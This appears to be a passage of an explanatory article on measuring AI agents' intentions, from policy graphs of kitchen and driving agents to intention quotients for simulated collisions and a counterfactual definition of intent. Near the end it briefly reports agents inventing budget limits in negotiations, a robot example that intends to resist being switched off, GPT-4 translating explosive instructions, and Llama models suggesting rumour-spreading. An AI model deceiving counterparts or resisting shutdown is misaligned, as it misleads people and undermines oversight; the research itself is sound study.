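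Suppose a cook spends 20% of its time in states with a value of 0.9, 10% in states with 0.6 and 70% in states with 0.2. At C = 0.5, the observer attributes an intention 30% of the time, and the expected fulfilment rate is (0.18 + 0.06) / 0.3 = 80%. Raising C to 0.7 reduces attribution to 20% of the time and increases the expected fulfilment rate to 90%. Lowering C to 0.1 lets the observer explain everything the cook does, but the expected fulfilment rate drops to 38%.

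The fulfilment score averages only values that have already passed the threshold, so at C = 0.5 it can't fall below 50%, however bad the hypotheses are. It also comes from the same graph as the intention values. Counting how often the agent fulfilled its attributed intentions in new recordings would be a stronger test.

In Random 0, with C = 0.5, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could attribute an intention to one trained cook 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment rate of 91%. They could attribute none to its partner on the other side of the counter, because it could not reach the pot or the service counter. The partner may have had a clear goal, such as passing onions across, but nobody had specified that as a desire.

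In Simple, the scores showed that one cook in each pair specialised in cooking and the other in delivery. Expected fulfilment was very high, but for the cooks who delivered soup, the observer could attribute an intention only about 15% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that these cooks seemed idle most of the time.

The algorithm's cut-off may account for some of this idleness. In Simple, the graph of one soup deliverer has an entropy of about 2.1 bits per step, so the probability of a typical path shrinks more than fourfold with each step and falls below 0.0001 at the seventh. Soup takes 20 steps to cook. A person would see a cook waiting at the pot with a dish as someone about to serve, but the calculation may stop before it reaches the delivery.

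Removing the cut-off would create the opposite problem. A cook that delivers several soups in every episode will eventually deliver another from almost any state, so its intention value would almost always be close to 1. Besides saving computing time, the cut-off limits how far ahead an outcome can be and still count as a current intention. The value of 0.505 might have been higher without it, since a cook that abandons one delivery normally makes another later.

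A cook that chose all its actions at random also had a high expected fulfilment score, although it had no aims. In a few states, random moves are likely to fulfil a desire eventually, and the threshold picks out exactly those states. In Simple, the cook spent less than 0.1% of its time in them. A high fulfilment score is therefore weak evidence of intention unless the observer can also attribute intentions for a good share of the time.

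### Why a predictable graph can be a bad one

Before they had intention scores, researchers often judged policy graphs by their action entropy. At the traffic light, this measure favours the graph that isolates red, even though a surrogate that uses it can't tell when to go up. The entropy in a state is

H_a(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

and the graph's entropy is the average over states, weighted by how often each occurs.

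In the graph that isolates green, the agent in "not green" goes left 68.4% of the time, down 15.8% and right 15.8%, which gives 1.216 bits. The agent in green always goes up, which adds 0 bits. The average is 0.95 × 1.216, or about 1.15 bits.

In the graph that isolates red, the three equally likely moves on red give 1.585 bits, and the mixture of left and up on "not red" gives 0.439. The average is 0.45 × 1.585 + 0.55 × 0.439, or about 0.95 bits. (The paper's 0.71 is what a graph with all three colours separate would score.)

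Counting every state equally, as Liu and colleagues did for their graphs, would reverse the order. The graph that isolates green would score 0.61 bits and the other 1.01. But equal weighting works here only because the rare state happens to be the important one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that equal weights give rare states a large influence whether or not those states matter.

The same thing happened in the kitchen. The table shows four graphs of one cook in Random 0, each built with a different set of predicates. The cook was trained to work with an imitation of human players, and the pair's mean reward was 107.99. Total entropy is the uncertainty about the cook's action plus the uncertainty about how the state will change.

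| Predicates describe | Total entropy (bits) | Action entropy (bits) | Surrogate's reward compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook, the pot and the objects | 2.17 | 1.70 | −107.99 |
| Also what the partner holds | 2.25 | 1.57 | −107.99 |
| Also where the partner is | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.61 |
| Also both facts about the partner | 2.40 | 1.49 | +8.61 |

The graph with the lowest total entropy produced a surrogate that earned nothing, while the graph with the highest produced one that matched the original. Adding the partner's location made the next state harder to predict, because the partner moves around, but the surrogate couldn't work without it in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other. Action entropy is a slightly better guide, since the best surrogate has the lowest value, but it still ranks a graph whose surrogate earned nothing (1.57) above one whose surrogate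 matched the original (1.65).

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose intention scores as the remedy, but in this kitchen the scores hardly differed between the four sets of predicates, so an observer could not have told from them that two of the graphs were useless as copies of the cook. A surrogate test can reveal this, but it requires access to the environment.

### Stretches without an explanation

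When the three desires don't explain some of the agent's behaviour, the observer can plot the intention values over the course of a run. If no value reaches the threshold for a stretch of the run, the agent may have a desire nobody has thought of. If a value is high but the agent doesn't fulfil the desire, the agent may have conflicting intentions or be acting irrationally, or the predicates may be merging states that the agent treats differently.

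Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on the same cook in Random 0. Between steps 40 and 70, the cook had high values for adding an onion to either of two pots before choosing one. They found no consistent order in its choices and suggested that it would do better to favour a pot that was not already cooking.

From step 200 to step 280, no desire reached the threshold. Both pots were full of soup, so the cook needed a dish, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. The cook's behaviour made sense once the observer looked at what the partner was doing.

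After step 300, the cook stood beside the service counter holding soup but did not deliver it. It alternated between turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter in front of it. This state was not in the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that the cook had learned to keep the counter clear so that dishes could be passed across it, and had never before held soup while an onion was there. This explanation is plausible, and placing onions on the counter in other runs could test it, but they do not report such a test.

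The procedure helps an observer find where an explanation is missing, but does less to stop them from inventing one. Adding a desire can only increase the share of time with an attributed intention, and the 2025 paper identifies no drawback to adding more. With enough hypotheses, however, an observer could find an "intention" behind almost any regular behaviour.

### A forecast is not an aim

The traffic-light agent shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an observer proposes that it wants to go left on yellow. The agent always goes left on yellow, and the light always turns yellow again eventually, so the full sum over paths gives an intention value of 1 in every state. Both scores are 100%, the same as for the desire to go up on green, which is the only one that earns a reward.

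*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) adapts the method to cars and allows a desire to contain a set of actions. An observer could then also propose "anything but up on red", but "anything but up on yellow" would pass the same check.

The intention value also includes events the agent can't influence. While the light is red, the value for going up on green is 1, although nothing the agent does makes the light turn green sooner. In the kitchen, the forecast that a cook will serve soup is partly a forecast of what its partner will do.

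Side effects are a further difficulty. Scooping soup out of a pot also empties the pot, so "wants to pick up soup" and "wants to empty the pot" have the same S_d and the same a_d, and the method can't give them different values. But people distinguish what someone intends from what that person only expects to happen. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that agents need not intend all the expected side effects of their intentions. For the same reason, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic of intention should not require an agent to intend everything that follows from what it intends.

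Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reply that desires are only hypotheses. People already attribute goals to machines from a few observations, and with the method, they must state those guesses precisely and check them against many recordings. The researchers accept that an attribution "may not be completely right from a formal perspective" but defend it as useful. They also use "desire" broadly. A desire may come from a reward function, a rule in the program or a statistical bias in the training data, so going left on yellow can count as one.

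This is a good defence of intention values as predictions. The check can rule out a desire the agent never acts on, as it did for the cook in Unident_s. But it can't distinguish a goal from a habit the agent carries out just as reliably. Many people who hear that a machine "intends" something will assume that thing is its goal.

Montese (2026), from the same research group, begins to address part of the problem in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. She points out that the intention value mixes how strongly the agent pursues an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. She proposes comparing this value with the *potential intention*, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire.

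In the soup example, suppose the cook chooses to scoop 80% of the time and to deliver 95% of the time, and the 0.9 in between reflects only the risk that its partner blocks the way. Perfect choices would raise the cook's value from 0.684 to 0.9, so it is not doing all it can to serve. Another cook might also have a value of 0.684 because its partner often gets in the way, even though it always makes the best choice. Its potential intention is also 0.684, so it can't do any better.

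This comparison can identify an agent that succeeds only because its task is easy to do by accident, but it can't rule out a habit. For example, the traffic-light agent goes left on yellow every time, so no policy could do that more reliably.

An observer could tell the habit from a goal only if the agent's situation changed. If going left on yellow began to have a drawback, or if the agent could make the light turn yellow sooner, the observer could see whether it still went left or tried to change the light. Recordings of its ordinary behaviour contain no such choices. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) suggest using access to the environment to try actions missing from the graph, which would show what those actions lead to. To learn what the agent wants, the observer would also have to let it choose under the new conditions.

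## Recorded car journeys: stopping at or ignoring a stop sign

An observer who has only recordings of traffic can't put a driver in a new situation to see what changes. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese and colleagues applied the method from the kitchen to such recordings. They built a policy graph from 830 car journeys of about twenty seconds each and asked, among other things, how often the car intended to ignore a stop sign.

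The journeys come from nuScenes, a public dataset that the company nuTonomy collected in Boston and Singapore for research on self-driving cars. For *nuScenes* (2019), Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for busy intersections, rare objects and risky situations. Percentages from this dataset are therefore a poor guide to how often things happen in ordinary driving. The labels describe the scene twice a second, which gives about forty steps per journey. Montese (2024), in *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, the thesis behind the later paper, explains that 170 scenes are missing because 150 had no public labels, 15 lacked the car's own steering data and 5 recorded its position wrongly.

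### Who was driving?

Montese and colleagues write about the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle. The original nuScenes paper says "we drive" and calls the car an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, but doesn't make clear whether a program was in control. In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), two of whom were among the original researchers, state explicitly that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously".

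Any intentions in the recordings are therefore those of several human drivers in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. No feature in the graph identifies the city, so a right turn across oncoming traffic in Singapore may fall into the same state as a right turn along the kerb in Boston.

### States, actions and desires

Eleven features describe each state:

| Feature | Possible values |
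|---|---|
| Speed | Stopped, slow, medium, high |
| Steering | Forward, left, right |
| Position in the lane | With the lane's direction, against it, on a dividing line, unknown |
| Progress along the road | Start, middle, end, in an intersection, unknown |
| Next intersection | Left, right, straight on, none |
| Stop area ahead | Stop sign, yield sign, place to give way before a turn, none |
| Crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler, other object ahead (five features) | Yes or no for each |

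These features allow 122,880 combinations. Many can't occur, but the recordings contain only about 33,000 steps, so some states must have very few observations.

A different problem is that the "next intersection" feature already contains the turn that the graph is supposed to predict. In Montese's thesis, its value is "left" if the car will turn left at the next intersection, which an observer at the roadside wouldn't yet know. The desire to turn left applies only in states with this value.

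The dataset doesn't label the driver's actions, so Montese and colleagues inferred them from speed, acceleration and steering angle, using ten labels such as "idle", "go straight", "brake" and "accelerate while turning right". "Brake" means the car is losing speed faster than a set threshold, so a driver who lifts off the accelerator and coasts towards a stop sign may get the label "go straight".

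Montese and colleagues then wrote nine safe desires: to keep to the lane, turn left or right, change lane to the left or right, and brake or stop for traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians at a crosswalk and pedestrians elsewhere. Their four unsafe desires were to ignore a stop sign, a two-wheeler, pedestrians at low speed, and pedestrians at higher speeds.

### More ignoring than stopping

With a commitment threshold of 0.5, Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, with an expected fulfilment rate of 92.0%. Most of these attributions are of lane keeping, which is very easy to fulfil. A car moving forward in its lane, with no turn coming up, fulfils it by going straight, accelerating or braking.

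They could attribute an unsafe intention 6.2% of the time, with expected fulfilment of 85.9%, and a safe one 75.4% of the time. Those shares add up to 81.6%, which is 5.9 points more than the share for any intention, so the two must coincide about 5.9% of the time. Nearly every time the graph shows an unsafe intention, it also shows a safe one. The two can be compatible, since a driver can keep to the lane while ignoring a pedestrian.

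The stop-sign results are harder to accept because, taken literally, they mean that expert drivers collecting data for a car company intended to ignore stop signs more often than they intended to stop at them. "Ignore stop sign" was the most common unsafe intention, attributed 3.2% of the time with expected fulfilment of 90.2%. "Approach stop sign", the desire to brake or stop, was attributed about 2.3% of the time, judging by the separate daytime figures, and had expected fulfilment of 83.6%.

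### How one driver can do both

The definitions suggest a simpler explanation. Both desires apply in the same states, when the car is moving with a stop sign ahead and no relevant traffic light. Braking or stopping fulfils "approach", and any other action fulfils "ignore". The driver therefore fulfils exactly one desire at each step, but she can easily fulfil both over several steps.

Suppose a driver obeys the sign perfectly. When the sign first counts as "ahead", she is some way off and holds her speed for one second. She then brakes for two seconds, stops, looks both ways and pulls away. The two time steps in which she holds her speed fulfil "ignore", and the four in which she brakes fulfil "approach". If the stop line is still in front of the car as she pulls away, she fulfils "ignore" again, because she is moving near a stop sign without braking.

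A policy graph may put many of these steps into one state. Suppose that cars in that state brake at 40% of steps, and that after any step a car has an 80% chance of still being in the state and a 20% chance of having left for good. The intention value for "approach" is the chance that the car brakes now, plus the chance that it doesn't but stays in the state and brakes later:

I_approach = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × I_approach, so I_approach = 0.4 / 0.52 = 0.77

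I_ignore = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × I_ignore, so I_ignore = 0.6 / 0.68 = 0.88

Both values are above 0.5, so the observer attributes both intentions to every driver in this state. With the formula that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use for intention values, the two always add up to at least 1 here, because the driver must do one thing immediately and may do the other later. High fulfilment rates for both desires are therefore not evidence that some drivers obey stop signs and others don't.

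"The driver intends to ignore the stop sign" then means only that she will probably move near a stop sign for at least half a second without braking, which almost everyone who drives past one does.

### Other reasons for not braking

Some drivers in the recordings may really have failed to stop, but "ignore" suggests that they saw the sign, and they may not have. The feature comes from the map, so the graph counts a stop sign as present even if a parked truck was hiding it.

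Or they may have made a rolling stop, slowing to check for traffic without coming to a halt. Montese and colleagues think this is probably why "approach" sometimes goes unfulfilled. However, a driver who brakes firmly and then rolls through has fulfilled "approach", because a single step of braking is enough. Only a driver who barely slows would fail, so the two desires can't distinguish a full stop from a rolling one.

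The map could also be wrong. Fong and colleagues describe how annotators drew stop areas and other road features by hand on overhead images of the road. The graph-building program checks a rectangle in front of the car for these areas. If an annotator gave a stop area the wrong type, a driver would seem to ignore a sign that doesn't exist.

The most likely explanation is that the state doesn't include the distance to the sign or whether the driver has already stopped. Drivers have no reason to brake when they are still far from the sign or have already stopped at it.

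Researchers could test much of this with the same recordings by finding each car's lowest speed as it passed each sign. That would distinguish full stops, rolling stops and failures to slow down. The recordings still wouldn't show whether a driver who failed to slow down had noticed the sign, because all six of the car's cameras point outwards.

### Lights without colours

Montese and colleagues knew that the nuScenes map gives the position of each traffic light but not its colour, so they treated every light as red. The desire to brake or stop for a light had an expected fulfilment of 83.6%, and they attributed most of the shortfall to lights that were actually green.

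Suppose a driver always brakes for red lights and never for green, and half the lights she meets are red. If the graph leaves out the colour, it gives a single braking probability of 0.5. It would give the same probability for a driver who met only red lights and ran half of them, and more recordings without the colour wouldn't distinguish the two drivers.

The researchers did not list an "ignore red light" desire. If they had, and had still assumed that every light was red, they would have counted each driver who went through on green as ignoring a red light. Their "ignore stop sign" desire has a similar flaw, but the missing facts are less obvious.

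### No stop signs at night

Montese and colleagues also built separate graphs for different conditions. Rain made little difference to the stop-sign results, but at night both intentions disappeared:

| Condition | "Approach" attributed | Expected fulfilment | "Ignore" attributed | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2.6% | 83.6% | 3.6% | 90.1% |
| Night | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| No rain | 2.3% | 84.3% | 3.2% | 90.1% |
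| Rain | 2.0% | 84.3% | 3.3% | 89.5% |

They suggest the cause may be a weakness in the vehicle's visual system, errors in the traffic sign labels, or night-time recordings from areas without stop signs.

Whenever a car is moving near a stop sign, the two intention values add up to at least 1, so at least one of them should reach the threshold. Neither ever does in the night-time recordings, so those recordings must contain practically no such moments. The two zeros are therefore not evidence of how people drive in the dark.

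A weak visual system can't be the cause either, because people drove the cars and the sign locations come from the map. The map is the same by day and by night, so an error in it could matter only if the night-time journeys were in different places from the daytime ones.

At least 66 of the 99 night scenes come from two districts of Singapore, One North and Holland Village, according to *PreSight* (2024), which divides the same dataset by district to test software that helps cars perceive their surroundings. These districts supply only 31.5% of the labelled frames overall. The cause is where the cars drove at night. Those routes may have had no stop signs, or the map may omit them there.

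### A missing line and an unexplained stop

Montese and colleagues examined one journey, scene 1084, for which they could compare the graph with the video. The car joins a main road and starts moving into a lane further left. Another vehicle then cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling, and the car's driver brakes almost to a halt. Once the other vehicle has slowed too, she completes the lane change.

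The graph detected the lane change too late. Seven seconds into the scene, it gave lane keeping an intention value of 0.993, although the video shows that the driver had started to move left shortly after joining the main road. The researchers traced the delay to the map, which omits part of a line between two lanes. The desire to change lane applies only when the car is on such a line, so where the line was missing, the car seemed to be driving normally in its lane. The intention value could be high despite this error because it measures how predictable the car is, assuming that the description of its state is correct.

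Three seconds later, the car was almost stationary on a dividing line. The graph now gave a value of 0.589 to changing lane to the *right*. The graph's explanation for braking was that it furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising the value of that intention by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had the same chance of raising the value for a right-hand lane change by 0.411, so braking was a poor choice by this measure.

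The video clearly shows that she braked to avoid a collision. Montese and colleagues recognise that braking probably served a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding obstacles. Montese's earlier thesis had included obstacle-avoidance desires.

In her 2026 paper, Montese returns to the same kind of scene and gives the answer the method might produce with a suitable desire: the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. This explanation is much better, but it comes from a person who already understood the scene. The eleven features record only that an object is ahead, which was true before the other vehicle cut in and while the car was braking. Unless the state also includes how that object is moving, the graph would produce the same explanation for a driver slowing down behind a line of traffic.

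## A simulated collision: telling intent from accident

A simulation can show what would have happened if a driver had acted differently, which the nuScenes recordings can't. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that hits a pedestrian and asked whether its program behaved as it would if it were trying to hit someone.

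Cano Córdoba and colleagues were aiming for accountability. Developers can rarely prove that a driving program is safe before they release it, so investigators may have to examine it after it has hurt someone. The researchers think it plausible that a manufacturer should face a higher standard if its car harms people intentionally rather than through negligence or by accident.

### The most careful and the most dangerous driver

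The method treats the collision as a set of states in an MDP and calculates the probability that the car will reach one of them from its present state. It does this for the car's own policy (P_π), for the allowed policy most likely to cause a collision (P_max) and for the allowed policy least likely to cause one (P_min). Two measures follow:

σ = P_max − P_min  and  ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

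The *scope of agency*, σ, is how much difference the driver's choices can make. The *intention quotient*, ρ, is 0 if the driver is as careful as possible and 1 if it does everything it can to hit the pedestrian.

Suppose a driver approaching a crosswalk could reduce the chance of a collision to 10% or raise it to 70%. If its own policy gives a 60% chance, the scope of agency is 0.6 and the intention quotient is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

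The result depends on which policies are included in the comparison. A car that never moved would never hit anyone, so including that policy would make ordinary drivers look more dangerous. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

If P_max and P_min are close together, the quotient means very little. Suppose the car is already skidding on ice, and the chance of a collision is 95% with the most careful driving and 97% with the most dangerous. A driver whose chance of a collision is 96.9% has a quotient of 0.95, although almost any driver would have hit the pedestrian. If the model of the ice were slightly wrong and this driver's true chance were 95.5%, the quotient would drop to 0.25.

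To assess a whole sequence of states, the researchers average the scope of agency and give each state's quotient a weight equal to its agency:

ρ(sequence) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

| Moment | P_min | P_max | P_π | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the crosswalk | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Close to the crosswalk | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
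| Skidding | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

In this invented example, the average agency is 0.40 and the weighted quotient is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0)/1.20 = 0.75. The unweighted average is only 0.54 because it gives careful driving during the skid the same weight as the earlier choices that led to the skid.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues report evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75, and of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. Both findings also require an average agency of at least 0.5, so the example above is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

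### The same collision on a drier road

The simulated street is 60 metres long, with a slippery stretch and a parked truck that blocks the car's view of the crosswalk. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The full model has about 120,000 states.

For the collision itself, the intention quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency only 0.18. The car drove almost as dangerously as it could have, but careful driving would have made little difference.

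The researchers therefore generated similar scenarios. They kept the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position the same at every step, but varied the slipperiness of the road, the length of the slippery stretch, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. Each new scenario had to be possible in the model and still end in a collision. They added five at a time until the result was conclusive or they had 100 scenarios. With 21, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and agency had reached 0.50, which was enough to judge the behaviour intentional.

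They then compared this car with two others. The thesis explains how they had programmed each one:

| Program | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street, hitting the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

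In the original scenario, the three programs were almost impossible to tell apart, but one scenario with high agency was enough to separate them. The final results match how the researchers designed the programs. This is encouraging, but the check covered only three handwritten programs on one street. The thesis notes that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intent.

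The printed definition of a collision also seems to contain a mistake. It counts any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. On such a narrow street, this could include a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, so the working code presumably requires both conditions.

A bigger limitation is that the extra scenarios are evidence about the program rather than about this collision. They show that the car would try to hit a pedestrian when it had enough control, but in the original scenario it had little control, so the collision might well have happened with a careful driver too.

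### Alternatives instead of frequencies

The intention quotient does not depend on how often the driver takes an action. If a car always accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, its behavior on ice gives almost no evidence of intent, because braking there would have the same result. A car that brakes in nearly every state could still have a quotient close to 1 if it accelerates in the rare states where someone steps into the road. A list of dominant actions would describe both cars accurately without showing which choices affected the outcome.

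The quotient also improves on the intention values from the kitchen and on Montese's comparison with the highest achievable value, because subtracting P_min removes whatever would have happened even if the agent had done its best to prevent it.

Like the intention values, though, it can't distinguish a goal from a habit. If the traffic-light agent's state includes its last move, the quotient and the scope of agency are both 1 for "has gone left on yellow", because the agent will certainly do this and another policy could avoid it forever. Both are also 1 for going up on green.

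The quotient can at least show avoidance. The thesis proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it. Never going up on red therefore counts as perfect avoidance, but so does never going up on yellow, where there is no penalty to avoid.

Scores in the middle are also ambiguous. The thesis suggests that they may indicate recklessness or negligence, as they did for the car that ignored the pedestrian. But it also says that an agent pursuing a goal may fall short of the best policy because its training ended early, it has several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. A score of 0.53 could therefore come from a driver that doesn't care whether it hits the pedestrian or from one that is trying to but does it poorly.

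The test needs an accurate model of the environment, as well as the agent's policy in a form that fits that model. For a car controlled by a neural network, investigators would first have to translate the network's behaviour into that form, at least for the states that matter.

### An aim or a side effect

Even with a perfect model, an attacker and a driver in a hurry might have the same policy. Both drive straight through the crosswalk, knowing they will hit the pedestrian. Their intention quotients are identical, but only the attacker is trying to cause a collision.

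Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that separates intended outcomes from unintended ones. An agent intended an outcome if some other choice would have been at least as good for the agent had that choice also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

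The same reasoning applies to the collision. Suppose that driving on will certainly hit the pedestrian and get the driver to her destination on time, while braking will avoid the collision but make her late. The hurried driver values arriving on time at 10, arriving late at 4, and a collision at −3. The attacker values only the collision, at 10. A third driver values the collision and arriving on time each at 6.

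| Driver | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes, but the collision happens anyway | Brakes, but arrives on time anyway | Brakes, but both happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Attacker | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wants both | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If a collision is guaranteed, braking becomes an even worse choice for the hurried driver, so she didn't intend to hit the pedestrian. If she is guaranteed to arrive on time, braking becomes better than driving on, so her aim was to arrive on time. The results are reversed for the attacker.

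For the third driver, braking is as good as driving on only when both outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend several outcomes at once. They also require the set of intended outcomes to be as small as possible. Otherwise the collision would count as one of the hurried driver's aims, because guaranteeing both outcomes makes braking as good as driving on for her too.

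In symbols, if π is the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y the set of outcomes, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at the values it has under π]

where E is the expected value. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which Y is fixed. If the brakes had failed and the car would have hit the pedestrian whatever the attacker did, she would not have intentionally caused that collision. This agrees with the verdict when P_max and P_min are equal, since an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

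Intermediate steps count as intended under this definition. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to acquire beans and resist being switched off to fetch coffee. If it were guaranteed beans, it could skip acquiring them, so it intends to acquire them even though it values only the coffee.

The agent's beliefs also matter. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted this death, but he didn't intend to cause it by hitting the pedestrian. Testing Louis in similar scenarios, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues test their cars, might provide excellent evidence that he wanted to kill his uncle and still lead us to the wrong conclusion about the collision.

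### Guaranteeing the outcome in practice

The table distinguishes intent from accident because it gives each driver's utility. An investigator wouldn't normally know this, and it is difficult to infer from behaviour, as the example of a walker on a grid will show. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition, in which the investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy.

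They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Ties seem to be an exception. When the collision is guaranteed, the attacker does equally well by braking or driving on, so she may drive on, and the observer would fail to detect her aim. If driving on were even slightly worse for her, she would brake.

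Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to existing experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a program learns to collect a coin. One program, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, still went to the far right when researchers put the coin in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its policy. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

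Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept giving hints, so it hadn't intended the user to say "apple".

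One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. Or perhaps naming the explosive made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

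This problem could affect any such test of a language model. In a simulation, an experimenter can guarantee an outcome without telling the agent anything else, but in a conversation the experimenter has to describe the outcome, and the description may itself change the model's answer.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into multiple-choice tests. In one question, a user has a headache, and the model can suggest a painkiller. In a second version, the user has already taken one. The model counts as intending to help if it chooses a helpful answer the first time and a different helpful answer the second. The largest models scored close to perfect and the smallest scored lowest, but the small models may have scored low only because they failed to notice the new information. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so its own results are partly circular,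 as the researchers acknowledge.

Another set of questions tested whether models intend unethical means to an end. In one, the only suitable job for the user is their boss's, and the model can suggest either spreading rumours about the boss or talking openly about the user's ambitions. The model counts as intending the unethical means if it suggests rumours here but not when other jobs are available. None of the models did this consistently, but two Llama chat models often chose the unethical option in both versions. That is still a concern, although the test doesn't count it as intent because the models didn't adapt their choice to the situation.

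### What a court needs to know

A court may not need to know the car's actual goal. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is mainly a tool for allocating responsibility. Judges have always inferred it from conduct and circumstances, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. In contract law, courts go by how a person's words and actions would reasonably appear to others, so someone who signs a contract to sell a farm as a private joke may have to sell it.

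The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence as degrees of fault. The attacker acts with purpose, while the hurried driver acts with knowledge because she is certain that she will hit the pedestrian. In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, knowing with "substantial certainty" that harm will follow can be enough for intent. A court could therefore find that the driver intended the harm, even though it counts as a side effect under the definition by Ward and colleagues. They say that their definition covers only direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome.

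The philosopher Antony Duff's account is close to theirs. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) summarises it, a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It is hard to attribute such a belief to a program that learns which actions earn rewards without learning what those actions cause. The program might accelerate towards pedestrians because doing so earned rewards in training, without predicting a collision.

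Gervais and Nay tested AI agents for some of the signs that courts use to infer intent. They asked an agent to build a web server and introduced a series of faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that their instructions didn't mention.

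The server experiment shows persistence, but the researchers had stated the goal in the instructions, so there was no unknown goal to infer. The negotiations are more informative because nobody had told the agents to mislead each other. The buyer may have invented a budget limit to get a low price, and guaranteeing it a low price would help test this. If it then stopped inventing a limit, it had probably made the false claim to get the low price.

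Gervais and Nay would hold a machine's developers, operators and users responsible instead of the machine, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's actions at work. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also focuses on people, applying the definition from Ward and colleagues to a system's design. An outcome is intentional if developers chose an architecture because it would cause that outcome.

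Gervais and Nay would consider five factors when deciding whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence, its opacity, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, and where its owners use it. Autonomy and persistence provide some evidence of a goal, but being unable to explain a system is no reason to think that it was aiming at the harm. Opacity may still be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, because otherwise a company could escape liability by building a system that nobody understands.

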